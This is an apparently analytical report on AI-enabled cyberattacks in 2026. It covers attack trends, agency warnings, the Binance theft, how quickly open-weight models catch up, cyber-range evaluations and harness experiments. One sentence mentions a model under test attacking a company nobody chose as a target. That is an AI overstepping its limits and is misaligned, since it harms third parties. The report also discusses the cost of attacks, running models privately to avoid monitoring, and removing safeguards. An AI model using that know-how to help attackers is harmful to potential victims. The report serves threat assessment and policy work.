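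Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential consequences. The study ran from March 2025 to March 2026, and the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers shifted towards work that implies they were already inside a network. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while tool-building fell by 12 per cent.

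Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. They also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, which probably overrepresents busier attackers. Attackers who ran open-weight models on their own machines would not appear in the data.

The catalogue has no entry for an AI that runs a whole sequence of steps and decides what to do next, the feature that distinguished the 2025 spying campaign. Statistics based on the catalogue can therefore include every step of an autonomous attack without showing that it was autonomous.

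### Are there more attacks?

Officials in several countries say attackers are using AI in real attacks. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined tools such as ARTEX with cheap open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to closed-weight ones. The effects ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems.

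Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency added that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. It thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

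Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). That is about 52 a day, nearly eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think that many of the breaches involved AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, and a single breach at a supplier could produce reports from many of its customers. The count also doesn't measure how serious each breach was.

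The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had used AI against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces that organisations can use to recognise ARTEX. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been, and ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

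It is unlikely that all these agencies are wrong about the rise, but its size is much less certain, because only Japan has published numbers and those do not isolate AI. Future counts will also be hard to interpret, because organisations now know what traces to look for and will recognise attacks that they would previously have missed or attributed to people.

### Black October

In the third week of October 2026, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people began to speak of "Black October". Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists eight sets of flaws and incidents from about a week, including Linux vulnerabilities that someone posted in the wrong group chat. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that emergency fixes came out after the details leaked.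 A flaw in GitLab, which organisations use to store and manage code, received the maximum severity score of 10 and affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years*, 2026).

These were mostly disclosures rather than attacks. In a disclosure, someone finds a flaw and makes it known, and if the finder is a defender, the software becomes safer once people install the fix. AI has made such discoveries far more common. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding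 rise in exploitation.

This statement and the "marked rise" that the same agency reported three weeks later can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Attackers may have launched many more attacks on old weaknesses while leaving most of the newly found ones alone. The Japanese figures fit this explanation, since they cover a period that ended before Black October began.

Still, an attack can follow a disclosure very quickly. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting an earlier GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure. In October, someone tried to use the maximum-severity flaw against the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system. The project rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw remained in other software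 that GitLab relies on. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes this as an attempt. It took up the project's time but was far less serious than a theft or a shutdown.

Damage can also occur without any attack. Several US agencies and Microsoft services suffered outages in November. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. According to Johnson, the outages seem to have come partly from organisations rushing to patch vulnerabilities that AI had found. It would be wrong to count them as AI attacks, but AI's growing ability to find flaws may still have helped cause them.

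### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, described by Futurism, found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the theft. He argued that the other steps needed no AI.

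How much of the $6.3 billion should count as harm from AI? One way to approach this is to compare the attackers' chance of success with the AI tool, p1, with the chance they would have had without it, p0. If the tool could only have helped them, the share of the loss attributable to AI is:

1 − p0 / p1

If they would have succeeded 90 per cent as often without the tool, the share is 10 per cent, or $630 million. If they would have succeeded half as often, it is $3.15 billion. Nobody can observe p0, because the theft happened only once, with the tool. North Korean hackers had stolen large sums from cryptocurrency companies long before AI agents existed, which suggests that p0 was not close to zero but does not narrow the range much further.

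Even from a precise share, we couldn't tell how much a halt would have saved. The attackers turned a tool that Binance used in its ordinary business against the company. Stopping the growth of offensive cyber capability would not have removed that tool, but stricter limits on what it was allowed to do might have helped. A tally of "losses from AI" that included Binance would mix harm from attackers' models with harm from victims' own use of AI, which need different remedies.

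### Why capability may not become harm

Models can now find zero-days in well-protected software, but the attacks that officials describe rely on old flaws. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that this is because most criminals want easy money and do no more work than they have to. Flaws that have been public for years still get them into plenty of networks, so they have little reason to look for new ones. As of mid-September, he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. If he is right, better patching of old flaws would lead criminals to start using AI to find new ones.

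An exploit is also only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site. The criminal would then have to find something valuable and profit from it. AI can help with these steps too, but the attack can fail at each one.

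Maschmeyer distinguishes *efficiency*, doing more with less effort, from *effectiveness*, reliably getting into a system, staying unnoticed and achieving the intended effect. He argues that AI makes attackers more efficient, but that attacks depend on deception, which models are bad at, and defense depends on detection, which they are good at. He therefore expects AI to help criminals against poorly defended victims and to help defenders in conflicts between states.

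The evidence since April supports part of Maschmeyer's argument. The NCSC finds the new attack tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be built for stealth. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the one skill that did not improve between two generations of OpenAI's models. But Maschmeyer also argued that models struggle to produce original attacks because of how they work. The zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found and the methods that the Astra models devised on Zero Energy are strong evidence against that.

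Cost, another possible barrier, now looks less important than it did in September, when Sanabria reasonably suggested that even tens of thousands of dollars per attack might discourage criminals. The median successful run on Zero Energy has since cost $168.

A shortage of skilled people has also limited attacks, including those by states. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research on Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine, which became cruder within weeks of the invasion as Russia used up its initial technical resources. An AI agent that could do the work of a whole team would ease this shortage. The article treats the 2025 spying campaign as an early experiment and says systems able to replace tens of experienced hackers for months could be feasible before 2030. The change from 1,000 prompts in Mexico to a single vague request in Argentina suggests that the need for human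 guidance is already shrinking, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

AI probably will not change attackers' goals much. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers a fundamental change unlikely, but considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient. Criminals who live off ransoms have no interest in destroying the economy that pays them. This is less reassuring when a state wants to cause disruption, or when a model under test attacks a company that nobody chose as a target.

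The harm may also be larger than it looks. Spies try to leave no trace, and victims may not know whether a person or an AI agent broke in. A catastrophe such as a long power cut would be hard to hide, so the absence of a publicly known one is good evidence that none has happened, but it is only weak evidence against undetected data theft.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

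The most direct dispute about severity is over what would have happened if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that year that the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought matched Mythos. More than a month after its weights became public, he saw little sign that much had changed.

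Lambert was answering warnings from the week of Mythos's announcement, and he later quoted three of them. They differ in how much they claim.

| Who | Prediction | What has happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | The spread of such capabilities to irresponsible actors could have severe effects on economies, public safety and national security | More attacks, including on governments, but no publicly confirmed harm on a national scale |
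| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, 9 April | Attackers with Mythos would have zero-days for nearly all software, and the result would be "chaos" | A flood of newly found flaws, which has mostly burdened the people who maintain software |
| Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, 10 April | Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster" | No direct test, since the weights of Mythos are not public |
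| Lambert, early autumn | More incidents, but no step change | Consistent with the official accounts so far |

Black October came a few weeks after Lambert's article. On 30 October he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. He considered Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two, and noted that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

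Lambert's argument has a weakness that the revision does not fix. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). They used that time to find and repair flaws. Events since August therefore show how the world copes with a strong open-weight model after defenders have had time to prepare. An accidental release in April would have given them none. Lambert could reply that attackers were also less prepared in April, before tools such as ARTEX existed. That is true, but criminals adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release, and defenders usually need much longer to repair and update their systems.

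The NCSC partly blames open-weight models for the rise in attacks, which counts against the idea that releasing them is harmless. But according to Johnson's account of CrowdStrike's findings, attackers are doing well with older open-weight models that are far weaker than Mythos. If those models are enough for the attacks seen so far, we can learn little from those attacks about what criminals would do with a model that can reliably find zero-days.

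Both sides also used words that are hard to test. A ten-day disruption of the European Commission's payroll, for example, is neither "fine" nor "an actual disaster". Lambert draws a more useful line between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure going down. By that standard, the warnings have not come true so far. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Whether those attacks succeed would be a much better test of the warnings than the few months since August.

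## How soon do others have the same capability?

Many of the attackers behind the autumn's incidents used open-weight models far weaker than the best closed-weight ones. How much more dangerous these attackers become depends partly on how soon they can get stronger models. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026 it has been roughly four to seven months. Some other ways of getting the capability are faster than waiting for an open-weight model.

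### Routes of spread

A developer that withholds a model can't control how long its lead lasts, because another company may build a comparable one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. OpenAI almost certainly didn't copy Mythos Preview in three weeks, so the two companies must have been making similar progress at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites similar AISI scores for the two models on expert-level tasks, 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos Preview was much better at developing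 exploits.

Distillation lets a developer catch up by training its model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable in this way to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking.

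Blocking such requests may therefore slow this route, but in Moonshot's case any delay was short. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, from October, as Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. Moonshot either taught the model these skills itself or found another source for them.

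Papers, blog posts and open-source harnesses spread know-how. Once a team has described how it got one model to find flaws, others can try the method on a different model. A team can delay publication or leave out details, but it cannot take back what people have already read or copied.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once, without the monitoring that runs on the developer's servers. Good security can prevent or delay a theft, but the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. If the thief kept the weights private, any measurement of how long the capability takes to spread would miss the theft.

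Buyers of resold access also get the capability without a lag. They use the developer's own service through someone else's account, so the safeguards stay in place, and the developer can end the access by finding and closing the account.

Attackers can often remove a model's safeguards after an open release, but they may not need to. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

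| Route | Delay | What could slow it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Weeks to months | Agreements between developers, limits on computing power | Only if the other developer withdraws its model |
| Distillation | Months | Blocking hacking requests and bulk collection of answers | No, but the developer can stop further collection |
| Published methods | Days to weeks | Delaying publication or omitting details | No |
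| Theft of weights | None | Security at the developer | No |
| Resold access | None | Checks on customers | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Open release | About 4 to 7 months | A developer's decision, or a law | No |

Open release also has benefits. Organisations can run a model without sending their data to its developer, and researchers can study how it works. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks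 of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models.

### AISI's July 2026 comparison

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of the lag. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it thought most likely to be the best at hacking when they were released. It then compared their release dates with those of closed-weight models that had performed about as well.

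AISI tested the models on 70 of its narrow tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including ten attempts at "The Last Ones".

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed-weight comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
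| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Ranges | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

The headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines two results for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. It was about 4 months behind on separate skills, at all four levels of difficulty, and about 7 months behind on long attacks that combined them. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats results from cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

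AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The tests were internal, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real and how much comes from which models AISI tested.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The token limit seems to matter less here than it did for time horizons. When AISI repeated the narrow tests with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight ones. A bigger problem was that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so in July nobody knew whether open-weight developers could match that jump as quickly.

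### Have open-weight models matched the spring jump?

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. In a joint test by UK AISI and the US's CAISI, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best closed models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder.

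The institutes did not use these results to estimate a lag in months, and any estimate would depend on which achievement one counts. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, which the US models reached on about half the tasks.

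Epoch AI's October estimate combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single score. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. Barry reaches the conclusion stated in his title, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The scores also suggest that GLM-5.3 did not quite match Mythos, although Lambert had assumed it did when he argued that an open-weight Mythos would have been "more or less fine". However, Epoch warns that some scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of five points may not mean much.

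In December, AISI found the first open-weight model at the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ranges. "Doing Life" is a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In "Doing Life Advanced", the machines are patched and the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the third range, Zero Energy, in every attempt they completed.

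| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | 3 of 10, average step 20 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the completion counts alone would be weak evidence that the models are equally capable. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, and the models' averages differ by only one step.

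AISI did not test exploit development, which had been Kimi K3's weakest skill. Moonshot's in-house score of 81 per cent suggests that K3.1 Pro has improved a lot, and the company reports 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. But Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed-weight models. So open-weight developers matched at least part of the spring jump about as quickly as they had matched earlier, smaller advances.

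### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from when people measure. AISI counted back from the day an open-weight model came out, whereas Epoch counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 came out in August. At its release, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind, which agrees with AISI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it falls. A defender who wants to know how long a new closed-weight capability will stay out of open-weight models should use the figure at release.

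The estimated lag depends just as much on which models are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared just under five months after Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than April's Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag was nearly seven months. The lag could be longer still, because Raschka notes that developers may reach a score privately before they release anything.

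Different skills also spread at different speeds. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks (70.5 to 65.6 per cent) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7 to 57.2). An open-weight model can therefore look closer to the frontier on one test than on another. The lag may be very short for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for it. Epoch also thinks GPT-5.5 looked closer to Mythos Preview than it was because several tests had become too easy for both.

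Statistical bias can also make the lag of open-weight models look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold will often have been lucky in the test. If evaluators test more closed-weight models than open-weight ones, the closed-weight group gets more chances at a lucky early result.

A model's lag in general ability doesn't reliably predict its lag in hacking. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been four months behind on its general index since January. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a December 2025 model in general ability but to a February 2026 model in hacking, so its lag was shorter in hacking. Kimi K3, by contrast, was only 95 days behind in general ability by Raschka's measure but did poorly on ExploitBench.

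### How large is the gap in capability?

A lag of a few months means more when models are improving quickly. If the time horizon of the best closed-weight models doubles every d months, and open-weight models follow the same path L months later, the closed-weight horizon is longer by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 months means the best closed-weight model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can, and a lag of 7 months means 2.8 times as long. If the closed-weight model could reliably complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open-weight model could do the same for tasks that take about 3.5 to 5.5 hours.

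| Lag | Gap if capability doubles every 4.7 months | Gap if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 7 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10 months | 4.4-fold | 2.4-fold |

The lag of open-weight models shortened between 2025 and 2026, but this does not by itself show that they are getting closer in capability, because the gap also depends on how fast capabilities grow. Under AISI's 2025 estimate of growth, the gap in 2025 was between 1.7-fold and 2.4-fold, so the estimated 2026 gap of 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold would be no smaller. But AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months also covers 2025, and using it for both years implies that the gap fell from 2.4-fold to 4.4-fold in 2025 to 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold in 2026. The second calculation is probably better because it relies on more data.

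The formula assumes that growth is smooth, that both kinds of model improve at the same rate, and that evaluators test them with the same harness and token limit. It also treats hacking as a single ability. Real progress is less even, and a modest gap in time horizon can separate a model that always fails at a particular attack from one that always succeeds. On Zero Energy, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro never succeeded and the Astra models succeeded reliably, a difference that a twofold or threefold gap does not describe.

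If the lag holds, an open-weight model matching GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, would arrive between January and April 2027, and one matching November's GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes a similar assessment from the NCSC that open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. The projection from the lag assumes that closed-weight developers keep advancing and open-weight ones keep following. If only one group stopped, the gap would change, and if only the closed-weight developers stopped, it could close within months.

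### What an open-weight attack costs

In AISI's July tests, open-weight models were much cheaper to run than the closed-weight models they matched. A full 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may vary.

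Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the new ranges cost about $42 each, but an attacker would also have to pay for failures. If a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one, each success costs $140 on "Doing Life", where three in ten attempts succeeded, and $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. Working exploits for real software have cost more, roughly $1,000 each in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), but an ordinary criminal could still afford that.

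Low prices can make up for some of open-weight models' lag. In the Lyptus study, raising the token limit fivefold made GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon 3.4 times longer, which is more than the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models at equal limits. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model could afford to raise the limit that much, but might gain less from it, because older and weaker models tend to benefit less from extra tokens.

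AISI used K3.1 Pro through an online service, where the provider could in principle notice an attack. An attacker who wants to avoid being watched has to rent or own powerful servers, at extra cost, because Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far too many for a home computer.

### What a harness can add

All these comparisons treat capability as a property of the model. Riegler and colleagues tested how much of it can come from the harness instead. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They then used seven copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, to search the program.

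The full harness included several parts the researchers had built by hand. One searched the code for suspicious patterns. Another supplied prepared inputs likely to crash a flawed program, and standard software detected the resulting memory errors. With these parts, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then switched off the hand-built parts and counted a flaw only if the model cited the right line of code or produced an input that caused a crash. The model cited the right line for two of the nine flaws and caused no crashes.

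| Set-up | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, by cited line | 2 of 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, by crash | 0 of 9 |

The system's ability came almost entirely from conventional tools and the people who set them up, so the result doesn't show that a good harness turns a tiny model into a skilled hacker. The pattern search and the prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. Riegler and colleagues had also improved the harness over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. An attacker facing real software doesn't know the flaws in advance and can't prepare for them, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how many flaws such a system would find in a real product. The experiment does show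 that a score for a whole system can't be read as a score for the model inside it, and that restricting access to the model would have removed very little of this system's ability.

AgentFlow provides better evidence about real targets. The system, which Riegler and colleagues describe, automatically searches for better harnesses. Using an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a production web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that allowed a sandbox escape. In a separate test with the model held fixed, success rates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. But the browser search used 192 specialised chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $65,000, which a state or a large criminal group could afford but most individual hackers could not.

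Better harnesses help closed-weight models too, so they don't necessarily shorten the lag. Riegler and colleagues accept that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build a good harness, but once someone publishes one, others can use it without that expertise.

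## Can hacking ability be held back while other AI abilities grow?

Halting only offensive cyber capability, if possible, would sacrifice far fewer of AI's benefits in medicine, science and ordinary programming than halting AI progress in general. Developers could do this by not teaching models to hack, if hacking has to be taught deliberately. But if the ability comes with better coding and reasoning, they have to remove it or block its use. The evidence suggests that skill at finding software flaws comes with general ability, while skill at exploiting them may depend more on how a developer trains the model.

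### Is hacking a by-product?

When AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, it said that further increases in offensive skill could follow quickly if that skill is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It is plausible that offensive skill is such a by-product, because most of the skills used in an attack are ordinary ones. Much like a programmer who is debugging, a hacker reads unfamiliar code, works out how it behaves in cases its author didn't consider, writes small programs to test guesses and keeps going when the guesses are wrong.

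AISI found similar doubling times for hacking and software engineering, which fits this idea. But the rates would also be similar if developers had trained their models on both.

Outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to hack, and none of them can check. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The blogger beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic trained it explicitly for hacking with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks.

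Anthropic's Opus models provide better evidence. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it chose not to train either Opus 4.8 or its successor, Opus 5, on cyber tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Mythos 5, with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: some success at finding a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
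| Open-source programs: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Long attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The first two rows come from one test, in which the model searches for unknown flaws at about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. On ExploitBench and the Firefox test, the model starts from a known flaw or crash and tries to turn it into an exploit.

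The rise from 2 to 99 exploits on ExploitBench is the strongest evidence that hacking ability grows as a by-product of other abilities, because Anthropic says it did not train either Opus model on hacking tasks. However, the training data could still have included writing about security, and ordinary coding practice probably includes fixing some security bugs.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, however, suggests that hacking skill depends on more than general ability. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests and finds flaws about as often, but it builds far fewer exploits. Mythos 5 may have had more relevant training, but it also belongs to a different class of model, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The gap also doesn't extend to every kind of attack. In AISI's tests, an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks and completed "The Last Ones"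 in 8 of 10 attempts.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 also suggests that building exploits takes more than general ability. The model was strong in general but weak at exploits until Moonshot gave it much more post-training.

Anthropic has also tried to limit hacking ability directly. ITPro quotes the company as saying that, while training Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The Decoder reports that the model's accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent, while Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its hacking ability stayed similar to that of Opus 4.6. So for one release, a developer improved a model in general without noticeably improving its hacking ability. The jump shown in the table came two releases later, with Opus 5.

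Evidence against the by-product thesis would include several generations of models with large gains in coding but flat hacking scores, even when testers worked hard to draw the skill out. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without. If the second copy stayed far behind at building exploits, leaving out those tasks would be a real way to slow the capability. But if the second copy could catch up with a little extra training, leaving them out would protect nobody once the weights were public.

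### One search, two uses

Even a developer with precise control over what a model learns would have to decide what to leave out, when the same ability can help both defenders and attackers (the *dual-use* problem). Suppose a program opens picture files and trusts the size that each file declares. A model reviewing the code finds that a false size would make the program overwrite memory it should not touch. The program's maintainer needs this finding to add a check, but an attacker could use it to start work on a malicious picture. Up to that point, the model has done the same work for both, and their requests may have been identical too.

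Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, into four categories. It prohibits some uses outright, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, because they help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes building exploits and testing a company's defences by attacking them, which security professionals do every day. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign uses include fixing known flaws and investigating an attack. For the high-risk category, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in who is doing it and with what authorisation, but a model usually cannot verify either from the conversation.

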